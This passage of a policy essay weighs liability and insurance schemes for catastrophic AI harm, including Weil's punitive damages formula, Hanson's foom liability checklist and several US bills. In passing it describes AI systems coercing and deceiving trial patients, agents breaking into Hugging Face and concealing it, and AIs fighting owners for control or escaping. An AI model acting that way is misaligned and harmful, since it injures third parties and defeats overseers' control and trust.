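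Weil is less clear about how large the total should be. He defines CT as expected harm, but later says that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done. The difference matters if the near miss was itself unlikely. Suppose again that a system had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing human extinction, which is an expected loss of $80 billion. It also had a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident with $10 million of compensable harm, and that accident happened. If CT is the expected compensable harm, $1 million, the punitive damages are $800 billion. If CT is the actual harm, $10 million, they are $80 billion.

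The company expects to pay for the whole risk only if the award is $800 billion, because a 10 per cent chance of paying that amount costs it $80 billion on average. With the smaller award, it expects to pay $8 billion. Weil calculates the clinical trial numbers in the same way as the smaller award, so they are right only if an accident of that kind was certain to happen. If the chance was 10 per cent, each patient should receive $200 million.

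Few if any AI developers could pay $800 billion, so the original problem returns. In the table, the extinction risk stays at 1 in 1,000,000 while near misses become rarer.

| Chance of a near miss | Award under the formula | Average payment if the company could pay in full | Average payment with $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $800 billion | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| 5% | $1.6 trillion | $80 billion | $5 billion |
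| 1% | $8 trillion | $80 billion | $1 billion |

If a company could pay its punitive damages in full, preventing only small accidents would not reduce its average payment, because the award grows as accidents become rarer. But a company with $100 billion that could not pay the full award could cut its average payment by nine-tenths this way without making extinction less likely, so it would have a strong reason to work on the failures that outsiders can see. Weil recognises this danger, but his formula protects against it only when the company can pay the award.

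The formula works better for smaller risks. If the chance of a near miss is 10 per cent, a company with $100 billion could pay the full award as long as the expected harm from disasters too large to pay for was no more than $10 billion, which corresponds to an extinction risk of about 1 in 8 million. Even at higher risks, the threat of losing everything after a near miss gives the company a reason for caution that ordinary damages of $10 million would not.

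### Who estimates the risk, and what courts would have to change

A jury would choose N after hearing experts from both sides. Weil suggests that the experts start from safety tests. For each route to catastrophe, some tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of taking it, and others the chance that a capable system would do so. If those chances were 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the combined chance would be 1 in 1,000,000. Adding up the combined chances for every tested route gives only a lower bound, because the tests can't cover routes that nobody has thought of.

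Weil wants the estimate to reflect what the company could have known beforehand, without treating the accident as evidence about the risk. Yet he also thinks juries are better placed than regulators, partly because the way a system failed reveals how dangerous it was. He told Filan that the accident may show what the company should have known, but that juries should not read too much into it. Jurors may find this distinction hard to apply when they have just heard how an AI coerced patients into a drug trial.

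The award is proportional to the estimated chance of catastrophe, so it varies as much as the experts' estimates do. If one expert puts the extinction risk at 1 in a million and another at 1 in a billion, the award is $800 billion under the first estimate and $800 million under the second. A jury that gave the two estimates equal weight would award about $400 billion.

Weil's argument requires juries' errors to cancel out, but even if they do, a company cannot pay more than its assets when a jury awards too much. Suppose the right award is $80 billion, and juries award $20 billion half the time and $140 billion the other half. The average award is right, but a company with $100 billion in assets pays only $60 billion on average.

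In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout adds that accidents closely related to a catastrophe may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates would be ad hoc. He suspects that companies would see a strong legal team as a less risky investment than more safety.

American courts would also have to stop requiring malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and accept awards 200 times the victim's loss in the clinical-trial case. Weil told Filan that he doesn't expect this from judges. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that an injurer escapes liability, but courts did not adopt their approach. A state legislature could remove the malice requirement. A statute would also give companies notice, which might answer part of the constitutional objection. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating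 Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considers sending some of the damages to an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall to a patient due $20 million for a $100,000 injury.

### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson tried to avoid asking a jury for the odds of extinction. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance and damages, D, of

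D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the victims' loss. Lawmakers would choose M, a sum of money, and F, a multiplier greater than 1. N is not Weil's N but a count of how many of these eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
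- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners.

The clinical-trial system plausibly meets three of them, since it was an agent with a wide range of abilities and it deceived people. If M is $1 million and F is 10, damages for the $10 million loss are $11 billion. If F is 2, they are $88 million. F would have to be about 5.7 to match Weil's $2 billion.

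Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about the risk of extinction, but both could see merit in the same liability rule. Hanson, who was less worried than many people, wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk was high and little harm if it was low. Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic people in the field, replied that he could see the scheme "actually helping" if countries enforced it worldwide.

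Their disagreement would probably return when lawmakers chose F, because someone who expects extinction has reason to want a bigger multiplier. Lawyers would also argue over every condition. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had a wide range of abilities, and commentators reported that they tried to conceal what they were doing. A plaintiff could argue for three more conditions: negligent monitoring, a fight for control and theft. With F at 10, those three would multiply the damages by 1,000.

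Weil finds the formula arbitrary. It gives every condition equal weight, and many of them are matters of degree. He would rather have juries roughly estimate the harm the company risked. He told Filan that a legislature could reasonably write a simpler formula into law if someone found a good enough one, but he doesn't think anyone has yet.

### Compulsory insurance and a nuclear-style cap

With insurance, the developer would pay premiums every year, whether or not anything had gone wrong. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a system modeled on nuclear law. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or whether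 they affected critical infrastructure. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap well above what it could normally pay, and it would have to insure against that liability. It could still argue that the victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

Weil opposes such caps for AI, but Trout thinks insurance would be too expensive without one. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make companies more careful, and thinks it would just make them do less.

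The $1 trillion disaster can be used to test this. If an insurer puts its chance at 1 in 1,000 a year, the fair premium for $200 billion of cover is $200 million. A precaution that halves the risk would save the company $100 million in premiums. The company would therefore buy it for $40 million, which it wouldn't do under strict liability with only its own $50 billion at stake. But it wouldn't buy the same precaution for $150 million, even though that would prevent $500 million of expected harm. With a high enough cap on cover, it would. Trout could be right about real companies if they run out of useful precautions sooner than this one does. A fall in activity isn't necessarily bad, though, since one reason for strict liability is to stop activities that do more harm than good.

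As with full cover, the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, plus any charge for ambiguity. An insurer that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000,000 might charge little more than $200,000 for the $200 billion of cover, so the company would skip the $40 million precaution.

### Would insurers study the danger?

Trout expects insurers to model the causes of catastrophes and inspect developers as well as set prices, because catastrophes are too rare for insurers to learn from past claims. No insurer could cover such losses alone, so insurers would form a pool. In a competitive market, an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals, but a pool with no rivals would keep the benefit. Nuclear insurers do inspect power plants, although they work alongside a regulator that can close the plants.

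Some AI insurers already behave roughly as Trout predicted. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), the insurer Armilla tests models for vulnerabilities before covering them and refuses to insure medical diagnostics and mental health applications. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, says insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how often a model makes errors.

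These tests are much better at measuring ordinary mistakes than rare disasters. If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, an insurer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000,000, the insurer would need about three million runs without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the conditions in which a catastrophe might happen.

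Other evidence suggests that insurers have been slow to examine the risks they already carry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in another survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The comparison is rough, because the surveys asked different people different questions. The paper also warns that the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months, so old claims quickly become a poor guide to new ones.

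This makes Trout's 2024 prediction harder to rely on for engineered pandemics, which are much more difficult to model than a chatbot promising the wrong refund. It doesn't refute the prediction, which concerned a compulsory pool that doesn't exist.

The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could also influence companies through executives' liability cover. If staff reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could sometimes use the report to refuse executives that cover. This might make executives fix problems, but it would also give them a reason to want problems left unrecorded.

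### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most AI cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes losses caused by AI. The broker Aon estimated that more than 90 per cent of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent, according to Hindustan Times.

*The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

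Verisk writes the standard policy forms that most American commercial insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, while another applies only to personal and advertising injury. Verisk was also considering an exclusion for AI agents. The broker Marsh told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere for cover.

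In the meantime, companies have some insurance. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that many traditional policies still cover AI losses, such as accidents involving autonomous vehicles. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) concludes that a victim of the Hugging Face break-in may well be covered by its cyber policy, even though the attacker was software. The developer is less well protected, because its errors-and-omissions policy would usually require an allegation of wrongdoing. Under strict liability, a developer could owe damages without having done anything wrong, so existing policies might not pay in the cases where strict liability changes the outcome.

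Policies written specifically for AI have low limits. Munich Re's covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is 1/4,000 of Trout's $200 billion. The chief executive of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that the biggest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Newsmax cites a Deloitte projection that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion a year worldwide by 2032. Paying for one $200 billion loss would take more than 40 years of premiums at that level.

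Catastrophic AI risk is hard to insure because the losses could be very large and because many customers could suffer them at once. The classical tests of insurability, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) traces to a 1982 work by Berliner, include whether losses happen at random and whether the insurer knows as much as the customer. Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. But three companies provide the models behind more than 80 per cent of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer with 10,000 customers who all use the same model has something closer to one huge risk than to 10,000 small ones. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not thousands of claims at once from a flaw in a shared model.

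Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they cooperate on data and standards. Several of the report's contributors work for insurers and brokers that would profit from such a market, but even they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. They also describe disasters costing more than $50 billion as nearly uninsurable in conventional private markets. If those markets covered only the first $50 billion of a $200 billion requirement, the other $150 billion would have to come from other sources.

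A law requiring insurance that nobody sells bans frontier development unless companies can set aside their own money instead. *Foom liability*, a reply to Hanson, recommends that the most ambitious laboratories insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author at first thought that liability like Hanson's amounted to a near-total ban, but came to prefer it to a ban or a pause. According to a notice for a February 2026 talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil was still proposing insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, together with strict liability and punitive damages.

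Trout and colleagues suggest two private sources for larger sums. One is a mutual insurer that frontier developers would own jointly. If five developers shared a $200 billion loss equally, each would owe $40 billion, which could ruin some of them. The other is a catastrophe bond, whose buyers earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The most willing buyers will tend to be investors who think the disaster least likely, so when experts disagree, the developer pays a price closer to the optimists' estimate.

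### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments often pay after a disaster even when they haven't promised to. Trout argues that since a government can't credibly refuse to help, it should charge for the risk in advance. Trout and colleagues also support a public backstop on economic grounds, because insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which froze construction and grounded aviation. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused an economic slowdown and insurers reacted in the same way.

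Some in the industry want a federal backstop too, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that the public could bear the losses while companies keep the profits. It finds much less scholarly support for fully state-funded schemes, except where the government is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

The company with $50 billion shows how large the moral hazard could be. Suppose the government agrees to pay everything above $10 billion if the $1 trillion disaster happens. At a 1 in 1,000 chance, the company's expected bill falls from $50 million a year to $10 million, and taxpayers take on an expected cost of $990 million. A fee of $990 million would cover that cost, but officials would charge only $990,000 if they believed a sceptic who put the chance at 1 in 1,000,000.

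Trout would require a developer to join a government programme before training a model above a certain size, and to pay a fee for that training run. To set the fee, an agency would decide how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a survey.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. It pays more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents predict that 20 per cent of the group will put the chance of a disaster above 1 in 1,000, but 35 per cent do, the people who gave that answer earn a bonus. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than others do, so honest answers should earn more as long as most other respondents are honest too.

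Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout would ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, make most of the respondents independent experts, and fine anyone who colluded. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even if it worked perfectly, it would reveal what experts sincerely believe, and they could be wrong.

The government would also have to set a single fee from experts' differing risk estimates. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the mean estimate for extinction or disempowerment was nearly twice the median, so a fee based on the mean would be nearly twice as high as one based on the median.

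Trout criticises the fees the government once charged nuclear plants for its guarantee. Each fee was the plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed rate, so it gave the owner no reason to take more care once the plant's size was set. The fee he proposes for AI developers might have a similar weakness, because he recommends basing it on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Two developers that used the same amount could pay the same fee even if only one had bought the $40 million precaution. To reward that developer, the experts would have to assess its models separately.

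The fees would help pay for safety research. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that liability alone would leave such research underfunded, because every company can use the results whether or not it paid for them. Trout proposes quadratic financing, in which the government adds to private contributions and favours projects with many contributors. The standard formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. One company could therefore attract a subsidy by posing as four, so the scheme needs a safeguard against this.

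Extinction is different because, as Trout notes, neither a government nor a company could pay for it. The fee would be purely a tax on dangerous training. The Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical groups put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent respectively. If such a catastrophe killed everyone and 1,000 training runs shared the risk equally, the concerned group's estimate would imply a fee of $16 trillion per run, at $10 million a life. The sceptics' estimate would imply $96 billion, which would still stop nearly all frontier training.

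## The standards legislatures have proposed and passed for AI

Compulsory insurance, training fees and punitive damages without malice would generally need new statutes, but legislatures have so far been much more cautious. By early December 2026, no American legislature appeared to have made AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes or exempted them from liability. Most bills that would change the liability standard had not got past a committee. California did remove one defence from AI lawsuits, with a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

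### Protection from the largest claims

Illinois bill SB 3444 would protect AI developers from liability for disasters that cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage, unless the developer was reckless or meant to cause the harm. The other conditions for protection are fairly easy to meet. A developer must publish a transparency report and a safety protocol that describes its tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, but the bill doesn't require it to reach any particular standard. The developer must have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so on a literal reading it could stop monitoring the model the day after release and keep its immunity. It can skip the protocol and the report if it doesn't reasonably foresee that the model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

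The immunity also begins abruptly, so a developer gets the most protection when its carelessness does the most damage. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an agent that sabotages a chemical plant. If 99 people die, their families can sue for negligence, and at $10 million a life the developer could owe $990 million, but if 100 people die, it owes nothing.

OpenAI backed the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes this as a change of approach for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills. Anthropic opposed it, as did 90 per cent of Illinois respondents in an advocacy group's poll. The state Senate set four successive deadlines for action on the bill between March and May 2026, then returned it to the Assignments Committee without a recorded vote.

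The Illinois law seems intended to spare developers from duplicate rules. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by accepting the EU's requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Compliance with another state's similar framework would also count. The law would lapse if the federal government imposed overlapping requirements.

The RISE Act, a federal bill, would shield AI developers from some liability when professionals such as doctors make errors while using AI to serve clients. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would override state claims against developers who met its conditions, but not claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It would do little to protect a developer whose agent attacked a stranger's network.

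### Fault rules that help victims

California's AB 316 became law on 13 October 2025. Under it, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an AI agent wrecked a wholesaler's servers, the wholesaler would still have to prove that the developer was careless, but the developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

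The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators, found no case in which a defendant had successfully argued that an AI system was responsible for its own actions. It cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada tried this argument and lost. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02.

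Business groups objected that courts might read California's AB 316 as barring all evidence about how an AI behaved, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The legislature amended the bill in September to protect such evidence. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* shows that the final law expressly mentions causation and foreseeability. The Assembly had already passed the bill 70 to 1 in May, so it probably would have passed without the amendment, but the change did answer the main objection. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records no Assembly votes against the final version.

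The European Union failed to pass a rule that would have helped victims more. The Commission's 2022 draft AI Liability Directive would have kept fault as the standard, but let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. This referred to agreement among the governments and legislators who had to approve the law, not among scientists about the risk.

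The break-ins of 2026 prompted several new proposals in the United States. At a hearing on 30 September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards despite having reason to know that an agent could hack. It would also apply federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage, and Murphy said executives could face prison.

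Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

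### Judging the model as if it were a person

Rhode Island legislators have twice proposed strict liability in a form that depends very little on estimates of catastrophic risk. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), the House companion of SB 358, would have made the developer of a very large model pay for injuries to people who weren't using it, however careful the developer had been. A victim would have had to show that:

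- the model caused the injury
- its conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done the same thing
- neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

This resembles an employer's liability for its employees. A delivery company pays if its driver carelessly runs someone over on the job, even if it hired and trained him well. The company is strictly liable, but only if the driver was at fault. In Rhode Island, the developer would be in the company's position and the model in the driver's.

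The wholesaler would have a good claim, because a person who broke into its network and wrecked its servers would have committed a crime. The developer could defend itself by proving that the model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. For example, if an AI doctor missed a tumour that a competent human doctor would also have missed, the developer would owe nothing. Courts already make that kind of judgement in malpractice cases, and they would not have to decide whether a developer should have spent $40 million to reduce a disputed risk of disaster.

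The test would be harder to apply to work that no human does. It would also exclude a terrorist's deliberate use of a model to make a biological weapon, because the user intended the harm. Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored the Senate bill, said it focused on accidental harms that the user never intended, and argued that it would encourage developers to take precautions. Her co-sponsor in the House, Representative Lauren Carson, pointed to self-driving cars and to AI in finance and health care, according to What's Up Newp (2025). Weil supported the bill and called it "balanced" and "innovation-friendly".

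A Rhode Island Senate committee held SB 358 for further study on 18 March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists the bill as dead from 20 June. The state's committees routinely hold bills for study after a first hearing, so the hold does little to explain why the bill failed.

Carson and three colleagues tried again in February 2026. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) covers AI systems of any size, and users as well as bystanders. The old bill applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or to expensive adaptations of them, which would probably have excluded Carson's self-driving cars. But the new bill would also make a developer immune from every other claim over an injury, including ordinary negligence, if the model met the human standard of care.

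The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), writing to the House Judiciary Committee on 26 March, objected that a developer has little knowledge of or control over how other businesses use its model. It also warned that the bill might stifle innovation and leave the state without access to the most advanced models. The argument about control is reasonable when a hospital connects a general model to its own equipment, but the bill already excuses the developer if the hospital's negligence led to the harmful conduct. The argument is much weaker when an agent breaks into a stranger's network during its developer's tests.

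Rose (2026), a member of a local privacy group, rejected the idea that a new industry deserves protection from lawsuits. He thought AI's immaturity and its substantial risks were reasons for accountability. Neither letter argued about how likely a catastrophe was.

### AI as a defective product

Other bills would extend product liability to AI. U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. It would let people sue a developer on any of four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Only the defect claim carries strict liability.

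The bill treats software as a product, which American courts haven't clearly done. It defines a system's design to include unexpected skills or behaviours, so a developer couldn't easily argue that a dangerous ability fell outside the design because nobody had put it there. Its definition of harm includes financial loss as well as injury and property damage.

In design cases, the victim must usually identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The bill requires this for the careless design claim, but it does not define "defective condition" for the strict claim. Judges would have to choose a test, and if they required a better alternative for the strict claim too, much of the difference between the two claims would disappear. Expert disagreement would matter most in warning cases, where the victim must show that the developer knew of the risk or should have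 foreseen it from the scientific knowledge of the time.

The wholesaler might not be able to sue at all. The bill offers remedies for harm to businesses, but it lists only government attorneys, individuals and classes of individuals as parties who may sue. The sponsors could fix this with a short amendment.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would also create a federal product liability claim. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) lists defective design, failure to warn and breach of warranty among the grounds for a claim. Barnes & Thornburg add that the draft would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, from the same session as SB 3444, would likewise cover failure to warn and breach of warranty.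 The New Jersey chatbot bill is narrower but stricter, because reasonable care would not be a defence.

The table shows how five measures would apply if an agent hacked networks that its innocent user had never mentioned. It assumes that the victims have a right to sue and can prove any carelessness, and that the careless developer was not reckless.

| Measure | Careful developer, $2 million loss | Careful developer, $2 billion loss | Careless developer, $2 billion loss | Latest status found |
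| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing, if it met the conditions | Returned to committee, May 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays | Law, October 2025 |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Pays | Pays | Pays | In House committee, March 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Pays if the agent was defective | Pays if the agent was defective | Pays | Referred to Senate committee, September 2025 |
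| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Pays nothing under the bill | Pays | Pays | Template for states |

### Disclosure without damages

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, a frontier AI law called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* explains that the act creates no right for individuals to sue. A victim who can prove negligence should still have an ordinary tort claim, so the act does not grant immunity.

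State Senator Mary Edly-Allen wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, an Illinois Senate Democrats statement on what appears to be the same bill. So arguments about catastrophic risk could win over Illinois legislators when the remedy was safety and transparency requirements. These requirements cost a careful company much less than strict liability would, and legislators can support them as a way to find out how large the risk is.

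Several federal proposals take a similar approach. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft requiring large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the government could enforce the act with civil penalties and injunctions.

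Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating a bill of its own. The bill would let the government ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. It would try to prevent disasters of roughly the size for which SB 3444 would excuse developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival House bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

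### Could Congress override state liability law?

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. But an executive order can't repeal state tort law, so a general override would have to come from Congress.

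The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in force.

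Liability is not one of those three subjects, but a clause like this can affect lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst during his heart procedure. Federal law barred states from adding safety "requirements" for devices that regulators had approved. The Supreme Court held that this blocked his negligence and strict liability claims, because a damages award also imposes a requirement. An AI developer might argue that a verdict against it for inadequate auditing imposes a new substantive obligation, though that argument would be harder to make about a verdict for letting an agent escape. Congress could avoid the question by expressly preserving common-law claims, as Blackburn's draft does.

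Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law could replace state strict liability with a federal fault standard.

Supporters of a federal override mostly complain about the cost of complying with different state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed. It estimated that an override would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions. The complaint applies less to strict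 liability because, as Weil pointed out, strict liability has no compliance rules that could differ between states.

### What decided the outcomes

The sponsors and opponents of these bills said very little about whether experts agree on catastrophic risk. Business groups in Rhode Island raised concerns about control and innovation, business groups in California raised concerns about evidence, and the national trade group raised concerns about conflicting rules. These are the usual objections to a new liability law, and an opponent could make all of them while believing the danger was real.

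But disagreement may have affected which bills legislators wrote. When Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, he said the parties "don't agree on much" but had found common ground on protecting children online, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office. The bill's findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them. A supporter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* compared AI to car brakes and aspirin. If sponsors chose these harms to avoid arguing about extinction, the lack of debate doesn't prove agreement is unimportant.

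Strict liability seems to have gone further for familiar harms. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, and the New Jersey chatbot bill got through a committee, but no comparable strict rule written specifically for AI catastrophes has advanced as far. These are only a few measures, though, and product liability had decades of precedent behind it. The results so far are consistent with the prediction by Abungu and colleagues that strict liability for advanced AI had less than a 15 per cent chance, but they don't establish that a lack of consensus was the reason.

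The patchwork argument has had little success in Congress, as the 99 to 1 vote and the changes to the FRONTIER Act show. The influence of concern about innovation is harder to assess, because bills that die in committee leave no vote to analyze, but that concern was not enough to win immunity for developers in Illinois.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, though experts doubt that existing law covers agents that act against instructions. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who should pay. The president has dismissed calls to slow AI development, so his administration's position fits Weil's claim that liability can appeal to people who doubt the risk, but it doesn't show that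 such people would accept *strict* liability.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The new majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are well short of the two-thirds needed in each house to override a presidential veto, and the Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. Any bill the old Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

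States may act sooner than Congress, but not necessarily on catastrophic risks. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to keep authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Under that division, a liability standard for the worst AI disasters would have to come from Congress, where it would need support from both parties.
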